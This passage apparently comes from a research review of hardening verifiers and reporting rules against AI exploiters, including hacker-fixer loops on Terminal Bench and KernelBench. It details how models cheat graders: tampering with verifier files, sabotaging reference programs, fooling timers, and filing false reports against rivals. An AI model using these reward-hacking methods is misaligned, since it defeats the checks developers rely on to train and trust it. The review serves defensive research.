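The best rule removed good agents at half the rate of the simplest rule when both removed bad agents at the same rate. Backfire did very well against agents that constantly filed false reports, because their own reports got them removed. It did worse than random against the fine-tuned chatbots, because it also removes good agents for honest mistakes. In the marketing simulation with agents told only to win, Backfire and EscRepVote had removed the same share of bad agents by the end, but Backfire had removed about twice as many good ones. EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 cases, so it is the safer choice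 for a designer who doesn't know which kind of bad agent to expect.

### Agents that learn the reporting rule

Ye and Steinhardt designed these rules by hand and tested them on four fixed types of bad agent. The agents saw their rewards and could change tactics during a simulation, but no one trained them to beat a particular rule. The mathematical analysis of reputations also assumes a constant share of false reports, and the paper says adaptive or coordinated attacks might still succeed.

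Under EscRepVote, an agent could build up a reputation and then file false reports against a rival that becomes dangerous. After 18 confirmed reports, for example, it could file two false ones and still have the same reputation as a newcomer. Several agents with poor reputations could also force a check by reporting the same target. Training exploiters against EscRepVote would show whether they find such attacks.

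The small model that checks reports looks like a better target, because it reads the reporter's stated reason along with the accused agent's recent actions. An exploiter could learn which reasons lead it to confirm a false report. Each success would remove a rival and count as an accurate report, so the exploiter's reputation would rise and the escalating penalty would never apply. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that their threat model excludes attacks on the checking model.

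With trained exploiters, a designer could also measure how much more an agent earns by abusing reports than by using them honestly, which removal rates don't show. This difference is the measured regret of the reporting rule, and the designer could try to reduce it by adjusting the penalty or the threshold for a check. Doing so would take a lot of simulation. When Ye and Steinhardt set the penalty factor to 1, 3, 5 and 7 in one chatbot setting, the scores were 4.43, 3.13, 6.61 and 3.64. They attribute such jumps to chance, as each score came from only four runs.

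## Can rules hardened by weaker agents withstand stronger ones?

Two research teams have tested this with automatic graders for AI agents. They let a weaker model look for exploits and repair the grader, then had stronger models attack the repaired grader. Ye and Steinhardt, by contrast, did not train any agent to beat their reporting rules.

Zhong, Segal and colleagues did this first in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (June 2026). Zeng, Zhong and colleagues followed in October with *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*. The teams overlap, and both describe their aim as weak-to-strong hardening, or using today's models to prepare rules for more capable ones.

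The rules are verifiers, programs that check an agent's work and assign the reward. Both teams used Terminal Bench, a collection of command-line tasks such as repairing software or setting up a server, and KernelBench, where an agent writes graphics processor code that must produce the same results as a reference program and run faster.

Verifiers like these are often easy to fool. Zhong and colleagues asked three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without seeing the verifiers' code, and the models succeeded on 323 (16%). Some tasks had several vulnerabilities, and on one, agents found three unrelated ways to fake the same result.

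### A hacker, a fixer and a solver

The June loop gives language models three roles and repeats these steps:

1. The hacker tries to earn the reward without doing the task. It gets up to three attempts, and after each failure it sees a summary of what it tried and why that failed.
2. If the hacker succeeds, the fixer studies the exploit and changes the verifier to block it.
3. The solver does the task honestly. If the new verifier rejects this work, the loop discards the change and the fixer tries again.

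The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if all three of the hacker's attempts fail. In that case it labels the task "robust", which means only that this hacker failed three times in a row.

Gemini 3 Flash played both the hacker and the fixer. To make up for its limited ability, Zhong and colleagues let the hacker read the verifier's code for most of the run and let fixers working on different tasks share their patches. The stronger models that attacked the finished verifiers saw only the task and their own workspace, as an agent in training normally would.

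### KernelBench

The 100 KernelBench tasks in the June study all use the same verifier, so Zhong and colleagues measured the results on one of them, a matrix multiplication. An attack succeeded if the verifier accepted the output and reported a speedup of at least 12 times. The first two columns show how often each model succeeded when it was only told to cheat. For the last column, Gemini 3.1 Pro also received descriptions of exploits that others had published.

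| Help for the weaker model | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro with published exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hardening | 76% | 61% | 62% |
| Neither kind | 20% | 61% | 52% |
| Shared patches only | 0% | 6% | 6% |
| Verifier's code only | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With both kinds of help, a weaker model stopped every recorded attack by two stronger ones. (The last row includes a correction that Zhong and colleagues made afterwards, because the loop had begun to reject honest work.)

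The second row matters most for judging the method. Without either kind of help, the loop classified the task as robust after two rounds because the weaker model could find no new exploits. Opus 4.7 still succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before hardening.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse against the same verifier, with its attack success rate falling from 76% to 20%. It comes from the same family as the model that did the hardening, so the two probably try similar attacks. A designer who had tested only with Gemini 3.1 Pro would have concluded that even the unaided loop removed about three quarters of successful attacks.

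Access to the code made up for much of this missing ability. On another KernelBench task, the weaker model read how the verifier calculated speedup, then twice cheated by sabotaging the reference program instead of improving its own. No attacker found this kind of attack in 49 attempts without the code.

Sharing patches helped in a different way, because an exploit that a hacker found on one task led to a patch for all of them. The final verifier for the matrix task contained patches from 13 other tasks and none from its own.

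The zeros should be read with some caution because each stronger model made only 49 unaided attacks, and a true success rate of up to about 6% is compatible with no successes. Zhong and colleagues also collected the attacks once, then scored the same submissions against every version of the verifier. This is a fair test of an attacker that never learns whether it succeeded, but a reinforcement learning agent learns this from its reward and can change its approach over thousands of attempts.

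The loop itself had not finished either. After 14 rounds, including those spent importing shared patches, the hacker was still finding new exploits.

### A harder test on Terminal Bench

Terminal Bench tasks have little in common, so a patch for one often doesn't help with another. Across 77 tasks, hardening with both kinds of help cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate per attempt from 39% to 17%. The share of tasks where at least one of its three attempts succeeded fell from 56% to 30%.

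Published exploits were harder to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate with eight of them fell only from 50% to 39%, and the most effective one still worked 73% of the time, down from 87%. People devised all eight, and Zhong and colleagues suggest that human exploits can involve creative leaps that agents currently miss. If future agents can make those leaps, these results are a better guide to their success than results from attacks that today's agents invent.

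A patch can block the exploit that prompted it and still make the verifier weaker overall. When the hacker could not read the verifiers' code but fixers still shared patches, confirmed success with the published exploits rose from 43% to 51%. The hacker had never tried attacks like these, so the fixers didn't defend against them. Zhong and colleagues think the patches also added new code that the attackers could hijack.

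Some tasks can't be repaired by changing the verifier. One requires an agent to erase a file securely, but from inside the test environment, secure erasure looks the same as ordinary deletion. The designer would have to change the environment or drop the task.

### Moving the verifier out of reach

Many of these attacks are possible because the verifier runs in the workspace that the agent has just been using, so the agent can tamper with the programs and files the verifier depends on. Zeng and colleagues therefore begin by running the verifier in a fresh environment and copying over only the files that the agent was supposed to produce.

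After this structural change, Zeng and colleagues ran a hacker-fixer loop for up to 15 rounds, with GPT-5.6-Luna as the weaker model on Terminal Bench. The hacker could read the verifier's code throughout.

They tested the results with GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which each made three attempts per task on 102 tasks. A language model judged whether each rewarded attempt was really a cheat. Opus 5 was the most successful attacker before hardening, and the study also tested it on verifiers that had been through only half of the procedure:

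| Verifier | Told only to cheat | Given published exploits | Able to read the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Isolation only | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| Exploit search only | 33.3% | 82.0% | 92.8% |
| Both | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounts for 77 of the 90 percentage points by which the success rate of published exploits fell. This makes sense because most of those exploits involve hijacking programs that the verifier uses.

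When Opus 5 was simply told to cheat, the reduction attributed to each measure depends on their order. Isolation came first and removed 40 points, and the search removed another 18. The search would have removed 37 points on its own, but many of the same attacks fail under either measure.

When the attacker can read the code, however, isolation alone lowered its success rate by 3 points and search alone by 6.5, but together they lowered it by 36. A likely reason is that an informed attacker in a shared workspace can tamper with too many things for a fixer to block them one by one. Once the verifier is isolated, the remaining weaknesses are few enough for the search to make progress.

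The search also improves the isolation itself, because fixers can shorten the list of files to copy, which is deliberately generous at first so that honest work gets through. When Zeng and colleagues stopped fixers from changing the list, Opus 5's success with access to the code ended at 86.6%, compared with 63.1% for the full method. The search removed only about 10 points after isolation instead of 33, so much of its usual benefit depends on controlling what reaches the verifier.

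On KernelBench, isolation, which included measuring speed from outside the submitted program, cut the success rate of uninformed attackers from 85.5% to 0% for Sol and from 93.1% to 3.1% for Opus 5. That left almost nothing for the search to improve against them. In June, bringing a similar rate down to 0% had taken eight rounds of patching.

Separate work also suggests that isolation matters. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built an automatic attacker that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten well-known benchmarks without solving any tasks. One round of patches stopped almost all of the original exploits, but when the attacker searched again, its success rate had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds of attack and repair brought the rate below 10% on those four, including zero on two of them.

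The paper attributes the difference to the benchmarks' original designs. Patches held where the agent and the grader were well separated and scoring was predictable, and failed where the two shared an environment. SWE-bench Pro doesn't fit this division neatly, because it was one of the four benchmarks that improved even though the paper's own classification lists poor isolation as one of its main flaws. The same automatic attacker was also used to guide the repairs and test the results, so the zeros don't show how well the patches would hold against a stronger attacker.

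### What more rounds of search can do

The October study has the clearest evidence on whether a designer can make up for a weak model by running it for longer. The model stayed the same throughout, and Opus 5 attacked the verifiers as they stood after different numbers of rounds:

| Rounds after isolation | Told only to cheat | Able to read the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.1% | 96.1% |
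| 2 | 18.3% | 76.8% |
| 5 | 13.1% | 72.9% |
| 10 | 12.7% | 67.0% |
| 15 | 12.1% | 63.1% |

More search kept lowering the informed attacker's success, but by less and less. Success fell by 19 points in the first two rounds, by 5.9 points from round 5 to round 10, and by 3.9 points in the last five rounds, from round 10 to round 15. If the gains kept shrinking at that rate, success would level off at around 55%. That is a rough guess from very few measurements, and some of the slowdown may come from tasks where the loop had already stopped.

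The problem is that the weaker model eventually stops finding exploits that a stronger one can find. Cost isn't the obstacle, since the full procedure cost about $1.45 per Terminal Bench task in recorded model fees, and a designer could easily pay for many more rounds.

Access to the code again made a large difference. When the hacker worked without the code, Opus 5's success rate with the code ended at 91.2%, only 5 points below the rate after isolation alone. Its success rate without the code ended at 25.8%, almost unchanged since the second round. This loop cost about a third as much as the full version, which suggests that it often stopped early because the hacker gave up.

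This advantage is largest when the attacker doesn't also have the code. After hardening, Opus 5 succeeded in 12.1% of attempts when told only to cheat, but in 63.1% when it could read the code. Access to the code helps a weaker model find holes it would otherwise miss, but doesn't make it as good as a stronger model with the same information.

Designers may find it hard to keep this advantage. An agent in training doesn't usually see the code that grades it, so the lower figure may seem more realistic. But many benchmarks are public, and Zhong and colleagues have published their hardened verifiers, so a future model could learn about them from its training data. It might also work out how a verifier behaves by trying many things and seeing which earn a reward.

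The average also combines two very different groups of tasks. With access to the code, Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts on 71.6% of tasks, and about 88% of its attempts on those tasks worked. Hardening therefore seems to have made some tasks almost impossible to exploit and left most of the others nearly as easy to exploit as before. Designers can remove the tasks that fail, but they need a stronger model to identify them.

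Zeng and colleagues also compared the loop with a single repair. For each isolated task, they showed the fixer up to 15 successful attacks together and let it patch the verifier once. Opus 5's success rate with the code was 83.3% when this patch had to pass the same checks on honest work as the loop's patches, and 72.5% without those checks, compared with 63.1% for the loop.

Attacks on the original verifier can't reveal weaknesses that appear only after a repair. In one software task, the fixer added its own tests, and the next attack interfered with a tool those tests used to compare results. The fixer replaced the tool, and later attacks targeted the replacement and then tried to skip the tests. The single repair added similar tests but kept the vulnerable tool. Opus 5 beat the single repair in all three attempts but failed all three times against the loop's version.

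The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the loop cost six times as much. But after only two rounds, the loop had already reduced Opus 5's success rate to 76.8%, lower than the checked single repair ever did, so the extra spending probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

### Keeping honest work acceptable

A verifier that rejects everything is impossible to exploit, so a fall in successful attacks shows improvement only if honest work still passes. In the June KernelBench run, Zhong and colleagues saved time by replacing the solver with a single reference solution and checking only that each new verifier still accepted it. The fixers blocked a standard way of submitting code for a graphics processor along with the exploits, and the check didn't detect this because the reference solution didn't use that method. The final verifier rejected every honest submission from Gemini 3.1 Pro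 and Opus 4.7.

One fixer had identified the problem in round 11 and narrowed its patch, but two rounds later the shared patches had reintroduced the stricter version. After the loop ended, Zhong and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash an honest program that the verifier rejected and prompted it for the smallest change that would let it pass. Honest success rose to 98% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 92% for Opus 4.7, and no recorded attack succeeded.

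Making the same correction to the round 5 verifier let honest work through, but it also raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's success at cheating from 0% to 61%. That verifier had been stopping attacks largely because it rejected nearly everything. By round 8, the verifier had better defences and no longer needed the excessive ones. A designer who looked only at Gemini 3.1 Pro's unaided attacks would have seen a 0% success rate in both rounds.

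The June Terminal Bench run did use a model as the solver, but honest success still fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, agents had to fix a program that fits a statistical model. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test stopped agents from faking success but also rejected honest solutions that changed the calculation in a reasonable way.

Stricter judgment overall can't explain most of the improvement in security, since honest success fell by about a seventh while successful attacks fell by more than half. Still, an 11-point loss in honest success would be a problem in training, because agents would often receive no reward for good work.

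The October loop runs three checks before it accepts a patch. A reviewer model looks for changes that weaken the tests or alter what the task requires. The system then reruns known honest solutions, and finally a solver attempts the task without seeing the reference or the verifier. The last check can catch mistakes the others miss. In one case, all 11 known solutions passed, but the new solver's program needed a file that the verifier no longer accepted. The loop rejected the patch, and the fixer restored the file without removing its defence.

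These are Opus 5's results on Terminal Bench with different checks removed:

| Checks on each patch | Honest success | Successful attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 91.2% | 63.1% |
| No known solutions | 87.6% | 65.7% |
| No new solver | 91.5% | 73.2% |
| No reviewer | 93.5% | 66.3% |
| None | 71.2% | 57.5% |

Before hardening, 93.1% of Opus 5's honest attempts had succeeded, so the full set of checks limited the loss to 2 points. Removing all three checks would have lowered successful attacks by another 6 points, but it would also have lowered honest success by 20 points. The results for individual checks are harder to interpret. Removing the new solver should mainly hurt honest agents, but it had no effect on them and seemed to make attacks easier. Some of the smaller differences in the table may therefore be due to chance.

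Honest success fell more on SETA, a collection of automatically generated command-line tasks, dropping from 95.3% to 90.3% for Opus 5 and from 92.5% to 84.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't guarantee that every legitimate solution still works, or that a task remains as difficult as it was.

Checks that run the code seem essential. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), a model wrote new tests to block exploits in software-repair tasks. Of the tests that gave a clear result, 62% rejected the known correct solution. In one experiment, a model acting as judge classified seven of eight exploitable tasks as repaired by the new tests, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

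### How much stronger were the attackers?

The October study fairly describes its test as covering "a present-day capability gap". OpenAI released Luna and Sol together in July 2026 (Schenck, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT‑5.6 models are here*), and they are a smaller and a larger model from the same generation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, another of the "stronger" attackers, had already appeared in the June study, so it is older than Luna. Only Opus 5 both came from a different developer and clearly outperformed the rest.

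The more capable of these attackers generally cheated more successfully after hardening. On Terminal Bench, Opus 5 had the highest success rate in honest attempts before hardening, followed by Sol and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their success rates at cheating with the verifier's code after hardening followed the same order, at 63.1%, 49.3% and 40.2%. The order was also the same on KernelBench, at 81.1%, 62.9% and 44.0%, but on SETA Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated more successfully than Sol. Three models are too few to predict how much a future one would gain, but these results don't suggest that the hardening works equally well against attackers of every ability.

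Both teams say the loop's main limit is that it can repair only what its hacker finds. In one October KernelBench task, the fixer made five successive repairs, the hacker then failed three times, and the loop marked the task as robust, but Opus 5 still found a way to fool the timer.

The choice of tasks also affects the results. All 102 Terminal Bench tasks in the October comparison were ones Luna could both solve and exploit, so it was sure to have something to work on. Luna would have much less chance on harder tasks, where only a stronger model can find the first exploit, and designers will increasingly need such tasks to train more capable agents.

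Rajan comes closer to comparing generations of agents, although no loop had hardened the verifiers he used. He asked two Claude models to write incorrect patches that would pass the tests for 49 software-repair tasks. Both received the same instructions, including part of the correct solution. He then ran each patch to check that it behaved differently from the correct one. Sonnet 4 succeeded on 11 tasks, while the newer Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 28 or 29 in each of three runs.

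If a designer had used Sonnet 4 to find exploits and had fixed every one perfectly, at least 17 tasks would still have been open to Sonnet 5.5. Some of the patches might be acceptable alternatives, since behaving differently isn't always wrong. But the newer model's success rate was also more than twice as high (21.8% compared with 8.2%) on a stricter count that includes only patches that fail on a case mentioned in the task description. A hacker-fixer loop would probably have done better than this designer, because each repair prompts a new search and the hacker can read the tests. Still, the result shows how many exploits a single generation of models can miss.

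Human experts also miss exploits. For *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), 23 engineers spent 404 hours reviewing and repairing software tasks, and the developers hardened every verifier. When Rajan had Sonnet 5.5 attack 100 of these tasks, once each with the agent's normal view and once with the tests visible, it found exploits in 23 of them.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) argues that more capable agents may find loopholes that didn't matter when a benchmark was built. Anthropic likewise reports that reward hacking in training becomes harder to reduce as models advance.

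Zhong and colleagues propose to keep updating the hacker. They argue that the loop works best when the hacker and the agent in training come from the same generation, since they are likely to find the same exploits. Their own results show that this can fail when the two come from different families, as it did with Opus 4.7. Updating the hacker also means that each new model needs a new round of hardening before its training begins, when the strongest available hacker may be its predecessor.

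## Does adding more exploiters substitute for a more capable one?

Designers have to test a rule with the exploiters that exist today, but they can usually run many of them. If stronger agents will eventually face the rule, designers can try to compensate by adding attempts, training runs and more varied instructions. Whether this works depends on why the weaker exploiters miss loopholes.

### More attempts at the same exploit

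The argument for a large population runs as follows:

1. Greater ability mostly makes an agent more likely to find an exploit, and few exploits are completely out of a weaker agent's reach.
2. A designer can make up for a lower chance of success with more attempts, better information or more computing power.
3. A large enough population of weaker exploiters will therefore find most of what a stronger agent would use.

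The number of attempts this takes depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose an exploit takes twenty steps and an agent has to get all of them right.

| Chance of getting each step right | Success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 7 |
| 80% | 1.2% | about 260 |
| 60% | 0.004% | about 82,000 |
| 40% | 0.000001% | about 270 million |

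An agent that gets 80% of steps right is a good substitute for one that gets 95% right, because it is easy to run the few hundred attempts it needs. An agent that gets only 40% right would need more attempts than anyone could realistically run.

Information helps by shortening the exploit. If reading a grader's source code cuts the twenty steps to five, the agent that gets each step right 60% of the time needs fewer than 40 attempts instead of 82,000. This may be why access to the code made up for so much missing ability in the hacker-fixer experiments.

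### Exploiters that miss the same things

The table assumes that every attempt is an independent draw. The argument against relying on numbers denies this:

1. Exploiters built from the same model or learning algorithm tend to try the same things.
2. If one of them is very unlikely to try an exploit, the others probably are too.
3. Adding more exploiters of the same kind therefore mostly repeats the search that the designer has already done.

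Suppose tests on many rules show that an exploiter finds a typical exploit 3% of the time. If each attempt has an independent 3% chance, a hundred exploiters will find a given exploit 95% of the time. But the same 3% could mean that this kind of exploiter always finds 3% of exploits and never finds the rest, in which case a hundred copies would do no better than one. Adding three exploiters with unrelated habits would then help more than adding 99 copies, because the four together would find the exploit about 11% of the time.

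Real attackers seem to fall between making independent attempts and repeating the same one. Opus 5, with access to the code, succeeded in 63.1% of its attempts on Zeng and colleagues' hardened verifiers. If every attempt had had that same chance of success, three attempts would have produced at least one success on 95% of tasks. The actual figure was 71.6%, because Opus 5 failed every time on many of the tasks it failed once.

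Changing the kind of exploiter can matter far more than adding another. In Hennes and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors matches, PSRO's worst loss was 423 points with a reinforcement learner but only 25 with AlphaEvolve writing the strategies. A different learning method, contextual regret minimisation, lost by 16 at worst and won by 165 on average after training by self-play. Growing the population did not prevent the reinforcement learner's large loss, but these results don't show whether its strategies shared the same habits or it was simply bad at the game.

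### Skill and style in games

A larger population might add skill or variety, and *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to separate the two. It describes the strategies of a game as forming the shape of a spinning top. Height represents skill, and a strategy near the top beats almost everything far below it. Width represents the variety of styles at one level of skill, where strategies can beat one another in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. The shape is narrow at both ends because few strategies beat nearly everything and few lose to nearly everything.

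A small made-up game shows how variety in a population can lead a search to stronger players. The game has three amateurs, one who always plays rock, one who always plays paper and one who always plays scissors, and three experts with the same three styles. Any expert beats any amateur, and players at the same level follow the usual rules. A search that keeps only its latest player can cycle through the three amateurs forever. Once the population contains all three amateurs, only an expert can beat every member.

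Czarnecki and colleagues prove a general version of this. They sort strategies into clusters by finding the equilibrium mixture of the whole game, setting aside the strategies it uses, and repeating the process with the rest. If a population contains a complete cluster, any strategy that beats every member of the population must come from a better cluster.

The theorem applies only if training can produce such a strategy. If the learning algorithm produces only amateurs, the search stops at three of them because it finds nothing that beats them all. An expert would then win every game. Adding a hundred more amateurs, or a diversity objective that rewards unusual ones, would not change that.

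Their own experiments have the same limitation. For each of several real games, including tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, they built about 1,000 players from standard search programs, varying the search depth to change skill and the random seed to change style. Starting with a population of the weakest players, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest available player that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size nearly all of them reached the strongest player. The replacements came from a table that already contained the strong players, so the process never had to discover one. Variety in the population prevented cycling, but the skill came from the programs that searched deeper.

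Covering every style would also be hopeless at the skill level where a real game has the most styles. Players can use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, then let the result depend on the pair of signals. Czarnecki and colleagues use this to show that for any pattern of wins, draws and losses among 47 strategies, tic-tac-toe contains strategies that produce it, and that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. Starting with stronger players avoids most of these styles. In games where styles become fewer at high skill, greater skill can therefore replace much of the variety, but adding variety can't make up for a lack of skill.

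### Does a search for exploits have this shape?

These results cover symmetric, zero-sum games between two players. A search for exploits is usually neither symmetric nor zero-sum, so the results apply to it only partly.

A lone exploiter faces no cycles against one fixed rule. Cheats A, B and C earn 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 under the original toy rule, and that ranking doesn't depend on any opponent. Cycles appear when the rule also changes. If the designer can block only one cheat at a time and moves the block from A to B, exploiters go back to A. A population of old exploiters is very good at catching this, because catching it requires variety but no new skill.

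When agents affect one another's pay, "beating" an opponent may mean very little. In the earlier example of two reviewers paid for agreeing, each earns 1 if both approve everything and 0.8 if both review honestly. Blanket approval exploits the rule, but neither reviewer beats the other, so a ranking based on wins can't capture the exploit.

It is also doubtful that exploits become less varied as agents improve. Czarnecki and colleagues found exceptions even among zero-sum games. In Blotto, where two commanders divide their troops between battlefields, players need to mix more strategies as they get better. The same could well be true of attacks on a grader, since an agent that can use more tools has more ways to interfere. A designer therefore can't count on needing fewer exploiters as each one becomes more capable.

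### When new exploits stop turning up

If a large population keeps finding the same exploits, the search looks saturated. Software testers have a way to measure this when they use fuzzers, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. When a fuzzer finds no failures, the testers want to know how likely the next input is to cause one.

The usual answer comes from I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts, developed it while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Suppose an attacker makes 200 attempts on a fixed rule, each of which finds one exploit or none, and five exploits turn up exactly once. Imagine that any one of the attempts had come last. It would have been a new discovery only if no other attempt had found the same exploit, and that is true of five attempts out of 200. If the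 attempts are independent, their order is arbitrary, so the next one has about a 5/200 = 2.5% chance of finding something new. In general, the estimate is

(number of exploits seen exactly once) / (number of attempts).

Five is a small count, so the true chance could easily be half or double that. The estimate also depends on what counts as a different exploit. If a designer counts every rewording of a cheat as new, the search will never appear to run out of new exploits.

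In *STADS* (2018), the software researcher Marcel Böhme applied this estimate to a fuzzer called AFL, which he ran for a week on a widely used image-reading library. He counted paths, meaning different routes through the program's code:

| Time | Inputs tried | Paths seen exactly once | Chance that the next input finds a new path | Expected wait for a new path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 63.6 million | 447 | 7 in a million | 1.6 minutes |
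| 24 hours | 124.8 million | 95 | 0.8 in a million | 15 minutes |

A tester can use these figures to decide whether another day of fuzzing is worth running. The chance of finding a new path is also an upper limit on the chance of finding a new kind of crash, if the tester counts every new kind of crash as a new path.

A related formula estimates how many paths the fuzzer has left to find by dividing the square of the number seen once by twice the number seen twice. After 24 hours, the estimate was that AFL had found 98% of the paths it could reach, which implies a total of about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week, so the estimate was too low even for the same fuzzer on the same program.

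### An attacker with different habits

The 2.5% is an estimate of the probability that this attacker's next attempt will find an exploit it has not found before. An exploit that it would find once in 10,000 attempts adds only 0.01 percentage points to that figure, even if another attacker would use the same exploit in a third of its attempts. The first attacker's records would not distinguish this exploit from one that nobody would ever use.

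Böhme (2018) states in *Assurance in Software Testing* that such an estimate covers only an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a fuzzer that is no more efficient. His example is a flaw in a phone app that appears only when the battery is low. A fuzzer that can't simulate a low battery will never find the flaw, however long it runs. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023), in *Reachable Coverage*, likewise define saturation relative to the code that a particular fuzzer can reach.

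A designer can estimate how many exploits exist by bringing in a second attacker and counting the exploits that both find. Suppose the first finds 40, the second finds 20, and 5 of these are the same. The first attacker has then found a quarter of the second one's exploits. If the two search independently, the first has probably found about a quarter of all exploits, which puts the total at about 40 / 0.25 = 160. If 18 are the same, the estimate is only 44. But two versions of the same model will find many of the same exploits because they search in similar ways, and the estimate will be far too low. The test is much more useful if the second attacker is a person or comes from another developer.

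### Repairs break the count

The estimate also requires the rule to stay the same, but a search that repairs each exploit as it appears changes the rule with every repair. Suppose 200 attempts find five exploits, and the designer blocks each one immediately. Every exploit is then seen exactly once, because nobody can use it again. The formula still gives 2.5%, but this is now just the average rate of discovery over the whole search, and it would be the same whether all five exploits turned up in the first ten attempts or in the last ten.

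Repairs also change what attackers do. In the toy example, exploiters that always used A moved to B once A stopped working, so the repair made B much more likely to appear. A repair can also add new weaknesses, as some of the hacker-fixer patches did.

To get a meaningful estimate of the attacker's success rate, the designer has to freeze the rule and run a new batch of attempts. If 200 independent attempts find nothing, the rate is probably below 1.5% (95% confidence). Three failures in a row, which were enough to end a hacker-fixer loop, are compatible with a rate of up to 63% at the same confidence level.

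Even with a frozen rule, the attempts may not be independent, because good attackers learn from their failures. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) studied fuzzers that use feedback to choose their next inputs. The chance that such a fuzzer finds a particular error rises over time, so the standard estimates, which treat it as constant, systematically and substantially understate the risk. A tester who stops when the estimate looks low enough might need to search orders of magnitude longer. *STADS* had reported reasonably low bias for AFL, which also adapts, so the size of the problem probably varies. The same concern applies to exploiters trained by reinforcement learning, which adapt even more than a fuzzer does.

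Discoveries that arrive in clusters cause the opposite error. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a case where the hundredth test reaches a long stretch of new code and raises the number of elements seen exactly once from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. Similarly, an exploiter that discovers it can edit the grader's files might report a dozen cheats at once, and the designer should count them as one successful attempt.

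### Bigger networks and voting rules

None of these estimates measures the effect of a more capable attacker. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) tested this on voting rules in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*. They trained more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to vote dishonestly under eight rules, in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

The networks had to learn to vote strategically, as in this example using the Borda count. With three candidates, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none. Suppose four voters have given A 5 points, B 6 and C 1. If a fifth voter prefers A to B and B to C, an honest vote ties A and B at 7 points each. The voter can make A win 7 to 6 by ranking B last instead.

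Each network received information about how much one voter liked each candidate and limited information about the other votes, such as which candidate would win each head-to-head contest. It output a ranking for the voter to submit. Holliday and colleagues measured how much the voter gained over honest voting and compared this with the gain of an ideal manipulator that had access to every vote.

It took larger networks to manipulate Stable Voting, a newer rule, than to manipulate Borda. A designer who had tested only the smaller networks could have concluded that Stable Voting was safe. Testing more networks of the same size would probably not have helped. Holliday and colleagues repeated the training with new starting weights and new elections and got qualitatively similar results each time, although they had too few repetitions for precise comparisons. This fairly directly supports the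 view that copies of an exploiter miss the same weaknesses.

Testing with weak manipulators also gave a misleading comparison of the rules. Networks with limited information gained little under instant runoff, which eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and counts again. But the ideal manipulator gained more under instant runoff than under some other rules. A designer who picked the rule that best resisted the networks might therefore pick one that does relatively badly against a stronger, better-informed voter.

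The networks' success also depended on what they knew about the votes and how voters formed preferences. With six candidates, networks that knew only how many first-place votes each candidate had could not profitably manipulate any rule except plurality voting and perhaps Borda, whatever their size. Under one of the three models of how voters form preferences, even the best networks could not profitably manipulate three of the rules. Theoretical difficulty was a poor guide to whether networks would succeed. Finding a manipulation of the Nanson rule is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow, yet networks learned to manipulate it profitably under the other two models.

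The experiment has one dishonest voter and few candidates, and all its networks have the same basic design. The networks achieved a smaller share of the ideal manipulator's gain as candidates were added, so trained exploiters may fall further short of the best possible one in larger problems.

### Sudden jumps

Testing weaker exploiters, however many, may not reveal what a more capable one would do. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built four reinforcement learning environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' network size, training time, precision of action and quality of observation. More capable agents often scored higher on the flawed reward and did worse at the real task. In some cases, behaviour changed abruptly at a certain level of ability, and performance on the real task dropped sharply. A designer who tested exploiters of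 several sizes below that level and extended the trend might not have predicted the drop.

Stronger agents also exploited more on average in later tests. The newer Claude model that Rajan studied fooled the tests on more than twice as many software tasks as the older one. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik et al., 2025) found that the average success of attacks on language models rises almost linearly with the attacker's general capability. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) found that the average success of such attacks also rises with the attacker's computing budget.

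The success rate of a particular exploit can jump suddenly even when the average across exploits rises smoothly. In the twenty-step example, raising the chance of getting each step right from 80% to 95% raises the exploit's success rate from about 1% to 36%. Exploits of different lengths make this jump at different levels of ability, so their average can rise gradually. A designer responsible for only one rule is still exposed to the sudden jump in exploits of that rule.

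### How much time does a capability gap represent?

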